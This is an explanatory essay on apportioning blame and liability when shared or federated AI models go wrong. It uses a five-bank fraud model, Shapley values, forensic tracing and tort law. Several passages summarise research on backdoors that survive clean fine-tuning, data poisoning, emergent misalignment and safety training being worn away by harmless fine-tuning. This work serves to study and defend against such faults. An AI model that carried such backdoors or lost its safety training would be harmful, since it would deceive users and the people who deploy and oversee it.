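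A member could make the shared model worse without malice, even by contributing data that passed every reasonable check. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree.

### What a firm inherits and what it breaks itself

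A firm that fine-tunes a contaminated base model on clean data may not remove the fault. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoored models that operate software still misbehaved on more than 90% of triggered tasks after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. These models were heavily contaminated, with poisoned examples making up a quarter to a half of their earlier training data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news stories, cut a backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The resulting model sorted 91.55% of stories correctly, against 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

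Emergent misalignment is easier to remove. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of good conversation, but 0.41% of answers to code-like prompts were still misaligned afterward, about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

The firm can also cause the problem itself by fine-tuning the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on harmless material can make those refusals less reliable. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows this for the open models Llama 2 and Mistral, which became easier to prompt into giving harmful answers after fine-tuning on maths problems, sentiment labels or code. The effect was worse when the data included harmful examples. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5%.

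According to research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training is easy to overwrite because it mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights. Filters that look for harmful text miss the training examples that overwrite it, because those examples contain nothing harmful. A study described in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to damage safety the most.

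This makes it harder to tell who is to blame when a firm's chatbot helps a customer do something dangerous. The builders of the base model may have passed on a fault, or the firm's own training may have weakened safety training that worked when the firm received the model. The customer can't tell which from the answer. An obvious check is to give the original base model the same request. If it refuses, the firm's training is the likelier cause, though a hidden fault in the base model might appear only with the kind of prompt that the firm's product uses.

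### What the defences cost

The best-known defence in federated learning is robust averaging, which replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates. The coordinator can take the median of the members' values for each weight, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. A rule called Krum instead picks the single update closest to its neighbours. In the five-bank example, all three rules remove Bank E's error and give 0.1.

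But like the charge on outliers, these rules treat errors and honest but unusual data alike. If Bank E's labels were right, and it alone had enough exporters to notice a new kind of fraud, the rules would discard what it found. *LEAN* (2026) calls this sensitivity to legitimate differences in data a critical weakness of robust averaging.

Some of these rules work well when members' data are alike. Zhao and colleagues tested Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual patterns in the updates, with members whose data came from the same source. As long as fewer than half the members had poisoned data, both kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero but reduced accuracy by one or two percentage points. Once most members had poisoned data, both failed, because contaminated updates were now the norm. With a third defence, FoundationFL, the backdoor's success rate rose even when most members had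 clean data.

Robust rules can also slow training. In tests with varied data, *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) found that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all took noticeably more rounds than its own method. One remedy is to blend similar updates before applying the rule, so that honest members' updates differ less. This takes more computing and can lower the share of bad members the rule tolerates, according to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026).

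Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, argue that a single shared model is the wrong choice when members differ. In their method, members share most of the network, but each trains its own final layer. Bank E's view of small exporters could then stay mostly in Bank E's own layer, though the other banks would learn less from that view even when it was right.

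Members can also filter their data before training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that attribution methods, which estimate how much each example influenced a model, can identify the examples that cause the most misalignment. These examples differ between models, so a list made for one base model may not suit another. Filtering depends on every member doing it properly, and it offers little protection against subliminal learning.

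Looking inside the model can reveal problems that tests miss. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters in fiction and elsewhere. This activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to search a fine-tuned model's weights for a backdoor's trigger. With its settings fixed in advance, the method found the trigger in all fourteen ordinary backdoors tested, though an attacker who knows about it may be harder to catch.

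Most ways of screening updates require the coordinator to see each member's update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, use cryptography that lets the coordinator apply a robust rule without reading any single update, even when members' data differ. This requires extra communication, which they reduce by having members send rougher estimates of their updates.

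## How should a loss be divided if everyone's part in it is known?

Even if we knew exactly how a fault got into a shared model, we would still have to decide who should pay for it. Several members may have contributed to the fault, and each may be able to say truthfully that the harm would have happened without its part. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person caused and chose, and thought it a mistake to blame whoever is in charge or the group as a whole instead.

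With a shared model, even the question of what each member caused has more than one reasonable answer.

### One loss, three measures

Suppose three banks, A, B and C, pool their records to build a model, and the model freezes good customers' accounts if more than 75,000 records are mislabeled. A supplied 50,000 mislabeled records, and B and C supplied 30,000 each. The customers lose $90,000. A's mislabeled records combined with either other bank's are enough to cause the loss, but B's and C's total only 60,000. The numbers come from an example in Ferey and Dehez's *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), in which three firms poison a fish pond.

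Under the but-for test, a party is responsible if the harm would not have happened without its wrongful act, assuming everyone else had acted as they did. There would have been no loss without A's wrong labels. Removing B's would still have left 80,000, so the loss would have happened anyway, and the same is true of C's. Only A is therefore responsible under the test, and it would pay all 90. A could fairly object that its labels alone would have harmed nobody.

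The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, looks at what each party adds to every possible group. If v(S) is the loss that group S would have caused without the others, party i's share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

where n is the number of parties and s is the number in the group. The formula is easier to follow as an average over orders. Add the banks' wrong labels one bank at a time, and charge the full 90 to the bank that takes the total past 75,000. There are six possible orders. If A comes first, the second bank tips the total, so B pays in one order and C in another. A tips it in the other four. On average, A pays 60 and B and C pay 15 each.

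Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make an act decisive. A's labels are already decisive, so A's degree is 1. B's labels become decisive after one change, the correction of C's, so B's degree is 1/2, and so is C's. In the paper's election example, someone who voted for the winner has a degree of 1 if the result was 6–5, but 1/6 if it was 11–0, because five other people would have to switch before that vote mattered.

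These degrees are not shares of the loss, since in the banks' case they add up to 2. Scaling them down to fit the loss would give 45, 22.5 and 22.5, but nothing in the definition justifies doing so.

How much the three measures disagree depends on how many wrong labels are needed to cause the failure. The table varies only this number and holds the banks' contributions fixed.

| Failure starts above | What is enough to cause it | But-for causes | Shapley shares (A, B, C) | Degrees of responsibility (A, B, C) |
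|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Any one bank | None | 30, 30, 30 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 45,000 | A alone, or B and C together | None | 60, 15, 15 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 55,000 | Any two banks | None | 30, 30, 30 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 75,000 | A with B or C | A | 60, 15, 15 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 100,000 | All three banks | A, B and C | 30, 30, 30 | 1, 1, 1 |

Under the but-for test, no bank is a cause of the loss in three of the five cases, although the customers lose 90 every time. The result is worst at the lowest threshold, where each bank did enough damage to cause the whole loss alone but is cleared because the other two would have caused it anyway. To avoid this, the legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of acts sufficient for the loss. All three banks are causes under this test in every row, but the test doesn't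 determine how much each should pay.

The Shapley value does, though it has its own oddity, since A pays 60 whether it could have caused the loss alone or needed help.

### Using the Shapley value to apportion damages

Ferey and Dehez recommend the Shapley value as a benchmark for judges because it is the only rule with four properties that suit the law:

- The shares add up to the loss, so the victim gets full compensation and no more.
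- A party that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- Parties that add the same amount to every group pay the same.
- If there are two separate losses, each party's total is the same whether a court divides them together or one at a time.

A companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), applies the Shapley value to harm that happens in stages. One example is the English case Webb v Barclays Bank. A bank employee fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt, and hospital doctors later negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The Court of Appeal put the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. It ordered the bank to pay all of the first amount and 25% of the second, a total of £81,947, because the fall had brought her to the doctors. The hospital trust had to pay the remaining 75% of the second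 amount, £84,006.

This is a weighted Shapley value, in which the weights reflect how badly each party behaved. With equal weights, the bank and the trust would have split the amputation damages evenly, and the bank would have paid £109,949.

The same method suits firms that build on one another's models. Suppose a supplier's bad data cause a loss of 30, the builder of the base model makes the fault worse and adds another 30, and a firm that fine-tunes the model adds 30 more. Suppose also that neither later loss could have happened without the earlier faults. With equal weights, each party splits the loss it added with everyone before it in the chain, so nobody pays for damage that came before its own mistake. The supplier pays 30 + 15 + 10 = 55, the builder 15 + 10 = 25, and the last firm 10.

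Ferey and Dehez also defend these results with two limits they consider basic to fairness. Any group of wrongdoers should pay at least what it would have caused without the others, and at most what its participation added to the loss. The Shapley value always stays within both limits when harm happens in stages, but not in the example of the three banks. B added nothing to the loss that A and C would have caused anyway, so under the upper limit it should pay nothing, but its Shapley share is 15. If any one bank's labels are enough to cause the loss, the limits contradict each other, because each bank should pay at least 90 and at most nothing.

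Ferey and Dehez acknowledge this contradiction in the similar case of two fires that burn down one house, and note that the Shapley value still gives an even split. In the pond example, they say it would hardly be fair for the first firm to pay for everything. That seems right, but accepting it means giving up one of their own limits. Their argument for the Shapley value is therefore stronger for a chain of developers than for rivals who contaminate a model at the same time.

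### Fault, knowledge and the cost of prevention

All three measures count only causal weight, so they treat a bank that planted wrong labels on purpose the same as one that bought them from a reputable vendor.

Weights can solve this, as they did in Webb, but when the parties act at the same time, they can lower the share of a party who is more at fault. Suppose B was three times as much at fault as A or C. The weighted Shapley value treats the banks' loss as 90 caused by A and B, plus 90 caused by A and C, minus 90 shared among all three to correct for double counting, and splits each amount in proportion to the weights. B gets most of the first charge (67.5) but also most of the deduction (54), so it pays 13.5. That is less than the 15 it paid when everyone was equally at fault, while C's share rises from 15 to 27. A judge who wanted B to pay more could instead triple B's ordinary share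 and scale all three shares back to a total of 90, so that A pays 45, B 33.75 and C 11.25. This method lacks the fourth property, so the shares could depend on whether a court heard two losses together.

Chockler and Halpern account for what a party knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility the party should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

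Bank B's blame is calculated the same way. Suppose B thought there was a one-in-five chance that A's labels were bad and, independently, a one-in-two chance that C's were. If B's own labels are bad, it has a 10% chance of being decisive and a 10% chance of having a responsibility of 1/2, so its expected responsibility is 0.15. If B thought its own labels had only a one-in-ten chance of being bad, its blame for sending them falls to 0.015. But Chockler and Halpern say the relevant belief may be the one a party ought to have had. If a routine check would have revealed the bad labels, B's blame goes back up to 0.15.

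*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) lowers an agent's blame when preventing the harm would have been costly. It takes the amount by which a different action would have reduced the chance of harm and multiplies it by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of that action and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. Suppose an audit would have cut the chance of the loss by 40 percentage points, and N is 100. A bank that skipped the audit has a blameworthiness of 0.32 if the audit cost 20, but only 0.08 if it cost 80. If N were 1,000, the bank that skipped the audit costing 80 would have a blameworthiness of 0.37. The choice of N is a matter of judgement, so two judges who agree on all the facts could still disagree widely about blame.

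The cost of correcting an error also matters for future incentives. Under the Shapley value, A would save only 60 by correcting its labels, although its customers and the other banks' customers would save 90. A would therefore not make the correction if it cost 70. B would spend 10 to avoid paying 15, even though the loss would still happen. The but-for test gives both banks better incentives here, but at the lowest threshold it gives nobody a reason to correct anything. Ferey and Dehez concede that their rule is designed for fairness after the event, and that the best incentives may require wrongdoers to pay more in total than the victim lost.

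None of these measures includes profit. If C earned ten times as much from the model as B did, each would still pay 15. There is a good argument that whoever gains most from a risky shared product should bear more of its losses, but that is a different principle from paying for what one caused. Members could apply the principle of gain by contributing to a compensation fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could pay claims without waiting for proof of cause. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites the American vaccine fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

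### When nobody seems responsible

Individual measures of blame can still assign little blame to each member of a group for a loss the group could have prevented. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each is almost blameless for joining in, yet together they wipe out the fish.

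One solution starts with the group's blame, which depends on how much it would have cost the members to coordinate, and then divides it using the Shapley value. If the three banks could have run a cheap joint audit, they can't escape blame by saying that correcting one bank's labels would have made no difference. They have a better excuse if secrecy rules made a joint audit impossible. Each member's share also depends on her own costs. In an example where a committee fails to pass a good bill, a member who could have changed her vote at a cost of 2,000 has a blameworthiness of 0.073, compared with 0.120 for a member whose cost was 500.

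Not everyone accepts that blame divides like this. The philosopher David Cooper, cited by Friedenberg and Halpern, compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which no one can divide among the ingredients. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) reviews cases such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which the individuals' responsibility seems to add up to less than the disaster calls for. Shapley shares always add up to the whole loss, which guarantees that the victim gets paid but not that all the blame is accounted for.

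The extreme case is a responsibility void, in which people together cause an outcome for which no individual is responsible. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009) argues that philosophers have been too quick to find such shortfalls, mainly because of the methods they use. In the bank example, there is a void at the lowest threshold if a bank is responsible only if it could have prevented the loss alone, but not if contributing to the loss under the NESS test is enough.

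In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees show that, in a large class of situations, a group without a dictator can rule out responsibility voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people answer for different features of the outcome. In a pool, bank A might answer for its labels, the coordinator for skipping a test and another bank for freezing an account, while nobody answers for the whole outcome.

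*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) reaches a similar result using a stricter idea of responsibility, under which a party is responsible only if it could have guaranteed a different outcome. When everyone can see the earlier decisions, a procedure always leaves someone responsible only if, however events unfold, one party can at some point settle the matter either way. A pool that decides by majority vote whether to release a model does not meet this condition. Giving the coordinator a veto would solve only part of the problem, because the coordinator would then be responsible for releasing a bad model, but not for failing to release a correction that the members had voted down.

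### What someone would have to find out

Every causal measure depends on what "without A's contamination" means. Ferey and Dehez compare what happened with what would have happened if the party had not acted wrongfully. For a bank, that means supplying correct labels rather than staying out of the pool. The two can give different results because A's correct records might have outweighed B's errors. But the first comparison requires knowing the correct labels, so leaving A's records out is much easier.

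The division also depends on who counts as one party. Suppose A had supplied its records through two subsidiaries, each with 25,000 wrong labels. With the threshold at 75,000, any three of the four contributors would be enough to cause the loss, so each would pay 22.5. A's total bill would fall from 60 to 45, even though the labels were the same. Members who adopt the Shapley value should therefore agree beforehand to treat companies under common ownership as one party.

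The rules for blame require different evidence: what each member knew, what it should have checked and what the check would have cost. Much of this is in the members' own files, which is a reason to make them produce it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from American law on toxic waste cleanup, which leaves it to each contributor to show that its share is smaller.

The but-for test needs the fewest causal facts. With three banks, it takes three comparisons, each with one bank's labels corrected. When harm happens in stages, the Shapley value needs only the loss added at each stage. Otherwise it needs the loss for every group of contaminating members, of which there are 7 for three members, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. The degree of responsibility may need nearly as many, although the search can stop once it finds the smallest set of changes. Only one of these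 groups actually existed, so the losses for the others are hypothetical. For asbestos cases, Ferey and Dehez suggest using the expected loss for each group, which would probably suit models too, since training involves chance. Finding those losses directly would mean retraining the model for each group, usually several times, so in practice anyone who wants Shapley shares for a large pool has to estimate them.

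## Can a failure be traced to the member that caused it?

A coordinator that keeps every member's updates can often work out which member's data caused a failure. But many coordinators throw the updates away, and some use cryptography that stops them from seeing any single update.

### Training again without one member

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The coordinator trains the model again without Bank E and gives it the importer's payment. If the new model lets the payment through, Bank E's participation caused the failure. Checking all five banks takes five more training runs, or several times that if the coordinator repeats each run to allow for chance. The other banks must also train on the records they used the first time, which they may since have deleted or corrected.

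Like the but-for test, this method can fail when two members have the same fault, for example because they bought the same mislabelled records. It also removes Bank E's good records along with the bad ones, so the new model may be worse for reasons unrelated to the labels.

Another method, which requires less work, is to keep the old updates and average them again without Bank E's. But the other banks' later updates already contain Bank E's influence. In the earlier example where no other bank had relevant records, the shared weight rose from 0.1 to 0.26 in the first round and to 0.39 in the second. Leaving Bank E out of the second average gives 0.26, not 0.1, because the other banks returned the weight they had received. The coordinator therefore has to add Bank E's effects from both rounds, 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.29, which accounts for the whole rise.

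### Scoring members round by round

The same shortcut makes Shapley values practical to compute. After each round, the coordinator averages the saved updates for each possible group of members and tests each average on data of its own. It uses the results to calculate each member's Shapley value for that round, then adds up each member's values across rounds. With five members, this takes 31 tests per round instead of 31 full training runs. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster version called GTG-Shapley, which skips rounds in which the model hardly improved and uses only a sample of the orders in which members could join.

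These scores are poor at finding bad data. Pejo and colleagues gave five members image data and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their labels with random ones. GTG-Shapley assigned the members 20.3%, 19.3%, 19.7%, 21.8% and 18.9% of the credit, in the same order. The member with 75% random labels received the most credit, but the scores varied so much between repeats that the differences mean little.

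A simpler measure, which compares the direction of each member's update with that of the average, ranked the five members correctly when the coordinator used plain averaging. It misranked them under two robust rules, placing the fourth member first under Krum and the member with clean labels third under Zeno. When members had different amounts of data, the measure mostly reflected those amounts. A member with 51% of the data got 56% of the credit, and one with 6% got 5%. A low score may therefore mean only that a member has little data.

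Stricker and colleagues tested whether Shapley scores predict how much performance a pool of four loses when a member drops out. The scores identified one member whose data were very unlike the others', and the model did best without it. For the other three, the order of the scores did not match the order of the losses. When the researchers divided the data more unevenly, one member had the lowest score in the first round and the highest in the second. The coordinator also needs its own test data to calculate the scores, and rivals may refuse to supply any.

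### Raising one's own score

A member can also manipulate its score. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, simulated pools of ten members and let the member with the lowest Shapley score change its own training to raise that score. That member had no access to the other members' data and could not interfere with the coordinator.

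Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the manipulator rose from last place to between second and seventh. Its share of the credit rose from 0–5.5% to 7–17%, where an equal share would have been 10%. A common filter for unusual updates identified the manipulator less often than random guessing would have.

The manipulation lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, which is close to Gao and colleagues' claim that it left accuracy intact. But accuracy fell in six of the nine cases, and the changes ranged from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 7.1. A real coordinator would probably not notice even the larger falls, because it would have no run without the manipulation for comparison.

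Pejo and colleagues had shown something similar under assumptions more favourable to the attacker. If a member knew the coordinator's test data and saw the other updates before sending its own, it could more than triple its GTG-Shapley score when members had similar data. It could also lower a chosen rival's score with only 1% to 3% of the test data. Pools use these scores to share out rewards. If they also used them to share out losses, members would have more reason to manipulate them.

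### Working back from one bad output

Contribution scores measure a member's effect on the model's overall accuracy, but the importer's complaint is about a single payment. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate how much one training record contributed to one output. Removing record z changes the model's error on output x by roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

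n is the number of training records, and ℓ(x) is the error on the importer's payment if "fraud" is taken as the right answer. The gradients give the direction in which each error rises fastest, and H describes how the average training error curves. A large positive result means that without record z, the model would have been less likely to classify the payment as fraud.

This requires no retraining. But H has a row and a column for every weight, or a trillion entries for a model with a million weights, so researchers approximate it. They also need the training records, and in federated learning nobody holds all of them.

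*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested an influence method called GAS on simulated pools in which a fifth of the members were attackers. Even with access to every member's records, GAS classified between 48% and 99% of members correctly, depending on the dataset and the attack, compared with the 80% that would result from labelling every member innocent.

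Their own method, FLForensics, needs only the updates. The coordinator saves the shared model and every member's update at regular intervals during training. When someone reports a bad output x, each member i gets the score

$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla \ell(x; w(t))^{\top} g_i(t)$$

where w(t) is the shared model in saved round t, g_i(t) is the member's update and α_t is the size of the step. The score adds up how far the member's updates pushed the model towards the bad output.

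Suppose Banks A to D have enough correctly labelled transfers to pull the weight back to 0.1 each time they train. In the first round, they leave the weight at 0.1 and Bank E raises it by 0.8. In the second, all five banks start from 0.26. Banks A to D lower the weight by 0.16, and Bank E raises it by 0.64. If α is 1 and the error falls by one for each unit the weight rises, Bank E scores 1.44 and the other banks score −0.16 each.

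A bank that has suffered a lot of real fraud would also push the model towards answering "fraud". FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, using an unrelated input with the same label. Members who have many records with that label score high on both, but an attacker scores high only on the bad output.

In tests with five datasets and three kinds of attack, FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of members correctly. Most of the simulated pools had 100 members, and the saved updates took up 3 to 22 gigabytes. The storage needed grows with the model's size, so a large language model would need far more. Attackers who planted their backdoor in only one round in ten were harder to trace, but their backdoor then worked 12% of the time.

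A more recent test, in *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026), had similar success in a smaller pool. Ten members trained a model to detect fake GPS signals sent to drones, and the coordinator tested each update on inputs designed to expose a backdoor. The coordinator flagged all 72 updates from the two compromised members and one of the 288 updates from the other members.

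But Bank E is not an attacker, and forensic methods do much worse when nobody has attacked. In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) had ten members fine-tune a language model, three of them on text that carried a hidden statistical mark. All ten followed the training rules. The original version of FLForensics identified none of the three. A version adapted to small pools identified between a third and all of them, but it also flagged about a fifth of the other members.

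Testing each member's update directly for the mark was no better, since it flagged more than half of the innocent members. The shared model had picked up the mark in earlier rounds, and everyone's next update started from that model. A coordinator that looks for contamination only after it has spread may therefore find it in every member's update.

### How secure aggregation removes the evidence

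*Beware What You Autocomplete* notes that federated tracing methods typically assume that someone stored the information from training. Even when messages are stored, secure aggregation can make them useless for tracing.

Suppose only Banks A and E train a model, and their values for the weight are 0.1 and 0.9. They first agree on a random number that the coordinator does not know, say 7.3. Bank A adds 7.3 to its value and sends 7.4, and Bank E subtracts 7.3 from its value and sends −6.4. When the coordinator adds the two messages, the random number cancels out, leaving a sum of 1.0 and an average of 0.5.

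If the random number had been 6.5, the same two messages would mean that Bank A's value was 0.9 and Bank E's was 0.1. The coordinator therefore could not work out from the messages which bank had sent the high value, however long it kept them.

In a pool of two, each member can subtract its own value from the sum to learn the other's, so a real pool needs at least three members. Real systems also use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that the size of a masked number reveals nothing about the value behind it. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), for example, the numbers wrap around at 2³², and the server recovers only the sum.

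Some tracing is still possible if the coordinator can request the summed updates of different groups of members. FedAttr roughly estimates a member's update by comparing sums over random groups that include the member with sums over groups that don't. It checks how much this update strengthens the hidden mark in the shared model, and combines the results over several rounds. In the main tests, it identified all three members who had used marked text, with no false alarms, and added 6.3% to the training time. When members' data differed severely, it identified only 67% of the members who had used marked text.

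The method makes members' updates somewhat less secret. In a pool of five banks, subtracting the sum of the updates from Banks A to D from the sum of all five gives Bank E's exact update. FedAttr avoids pairs of groups that would reveal a single member's update in this way, and Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much it leaks, assuming that members' data are alike. The method works only if someone marked the data beforehand, so it could show which banks had used a vendor's marked records, but not which bank had mislabelled its own.

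### The double black box

In *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025), Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues argue that federated learning makes medical models opaque in a second way. Doctors already cannot see how a model reaches its answers, and with federated learning neither they nor the developers can inspect all the data it was trained on. If one hospital's poor records lead to wrong treatment elsewhere, it may be impossible to hold that hospital responsible or to deter others from supplying poor records. The developers may also have to withdraw the model from every hospital and redesign it.

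Hatherley and colleagues also argue that federated learning rules out influence functions, because it is meant to stop anyone from inferring the training data from the model. This seems right for individual records but too strong for members, since FLForensics can identify a member without reading any records. The second black box is therefore partly a choice. A pool that saves its updates may be able to find the hospital at fault, though only that hospital can then look for the faulty records.

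But an update can reveal information about the records used to compute it, so rivals who joined on condition of secrecy have good reason to object to a permanent archive of updates.

### Sealed logs

One compromise is to seal the evidence and open it only after an incident. In *An Accountable Anonymous Data Aggregation Scheme for Internet of Things* (2018), participants sign and keep every message, along with the random numbers they used to encrypt it, so that an investigator can check it later. They keep these records only until the next run, which would be far too short a time to help a customer who complains a year later.

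Signatures can also show who broke the protocol's rules. According to *TAPAS* (2026), efficient protocols typically reveal that someone cheated but not who. In the TAPAS design, each member signs what it sends to each of two servers. The member is at fault if its two signed messages don't fit together, and a server is at fault if it complains about a message but cannot produce the member's signature.

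Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026), in *VeilFL*, propose tracing faults to anonymous members in two stages. A fault is either a second submission in the same round or an update above a size limit. After a fault, one committee reveals a code that links it to the same member's other faults but does not identify the member. A separate committee can reveal the member's name only when those faults reach an agreed number. This protects a member that makes one honest mistake. Each stage takes less than 5 milliseconds to compute.

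Mishra and colleagues assume that the two aggregating servers are honest, and they do not address harmful updates that stay within the size limit. Bank E's update could easily be one of those. To trace its labels, the banks would have to agree that the log can also be opened when customers are harmed, and they would need someone other than a rival to decide when that has happened.

### Whether one open model descends from another

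With open-weight models there may be no coordinator and no log, so investigators often have to establish first whether one model descends from another. A test by Nikolic and colleagues checks this by comparing only the models' outputs. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 160 models that descended from a given base and 2,400 pairs without that relationship. It identified 146 of the 160 models and wrongly flagged one of the 2,400 pairs. At that false-alarm rate, a search through 100,000 unrelated models would produce about 40 false matches.

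This test shows that two models are related but doesn't show which came first. Li and colleagues identify the parent by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two firms fine-tune the same base by equal amounts in unrelated directions. The changes from the base to the two new models are at right angles, so their cosine, a measure of alignment, is 0. The changes from one new model to the base and to the other new model are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71. The model that gives the lower cosine when used as the starting point is probably the parent.

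On 176 language models from 16 families, this rule correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs. It was less reliable at telling whether one model descended from the other or both came from the same base, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind of pair) of 82.4%. A firm accused of building on a rival's model could well say that both came from the same base. The method also needs the weights of all three models. Li and colleagues relied on publishers' declarations for the true family trees.

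Other tests give stronger statistical guarantees. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that returns a set of likely ancestors and lets the user choose the permitted error rate in advance. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives and the permitted error rate was 5%, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests of whether one model was trained independently of another, but they are resource-intensive and require the original developer's training data.

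A firm that wants to hide its model's origin may still succeed. *Stemma* (2026), which describes another test based on outputs, assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade detection. Proving descent also does not show that the parent model caused the fault, since the firm may have introduced it while fine-tuning.

### Using the evidence in a dispute

Signed logs can show which banks took part in each training round. Saved updates can show whose update was unusual, and a forensic score can suggest whose updates pushed the model towards freezing the importer's account. If the banks cooperate, they can retrain the model without Bank E to test whether it would still have frozen the account.

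None of this shows who was careless. Bank E's update, and every score calculated from it, would be the same whether the bank had checked its labels or ignored a warning from its own staff. The updates also don't record what the coordinator or Bank B failed to do. To prove carelessness, the importer would need the members' internal files, or a legal rule that presumes fault when the other side cannot produce them.

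## Whom can an injured person sue?

The importer whose account Bank B froze can sue Bank B, because the two have a contract. Some legal rules would also let the importer sue other members or the coordinator without first working out whose records were wrong. But most of these rules protect people who have suffered bodily injury or property damage, and the importer has only lost money.

An injured person who has no contract with the defendant usually sues in negligence or strict product liability. In negligence, they must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than it should have, and so caused the harm. In strict product liability, they must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Under strict liability, a person harmed by a shared model therefore doesn't have to find out what Bank E's staff knew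 about their labels.

### When one member cannot pay

Suppose a court finds all five banks liable for a loss of 100. It sets Bank E's share at 40 because of its labels, and the other four banks' shares at 15 each because none of them tested the model on small firms. Bank E is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under several liability, each bank owes only its own share, so the importer collects 60 and bears the other 40. Under joint and several liability, the importer can collect the whole 100 from any one of the banks. If it chooses Bank B, Bank B can recover the other banks' shares from them through a right of recourse. It gets 15 each from Banks A, C and D and nothing from Bank E, so it ends up paying 55. Some legal systems instead divide Bank E's share among the solvent parties.

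| Rule | Importer receives | Bank B finally pays | Banks A, C and D each pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Joint and several, Bank B bears the missing share | 100 | 55 | 15 |
| Joint and several, solvent banks divide the missing share | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Joint and several liability also shifts much of the work of tracing fault from the customer to the members. The importer can leave Bank B to prove how much of the fault was Bank E's, which may require updates that the pool has deleted. But the rule applies only to parties that are themselves liable, so Bank A owes nothing if its labels were clean and it took reasonable care.

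Many American states have restricted joint and several liability. California keeps it for financial losses, but in most injury cases there, each wrongdoer is liable only for its share of non-financial harm, such as pain.

### Three American cases with missing proof

A claim normally fails if the injured person cannot show which of several parties caused the harm, even if all of them behaved badly. American courts have sometimes made exceptions.

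In Summers v. Tice (1948), two men hunting quail with Charles Summers fired shotguns in his direction, and pellets hit him in the eye and lip. Both men had been careless, but nobody could show whose shot had injured his eye. The Supreme Court of California held that each hunter was liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it.
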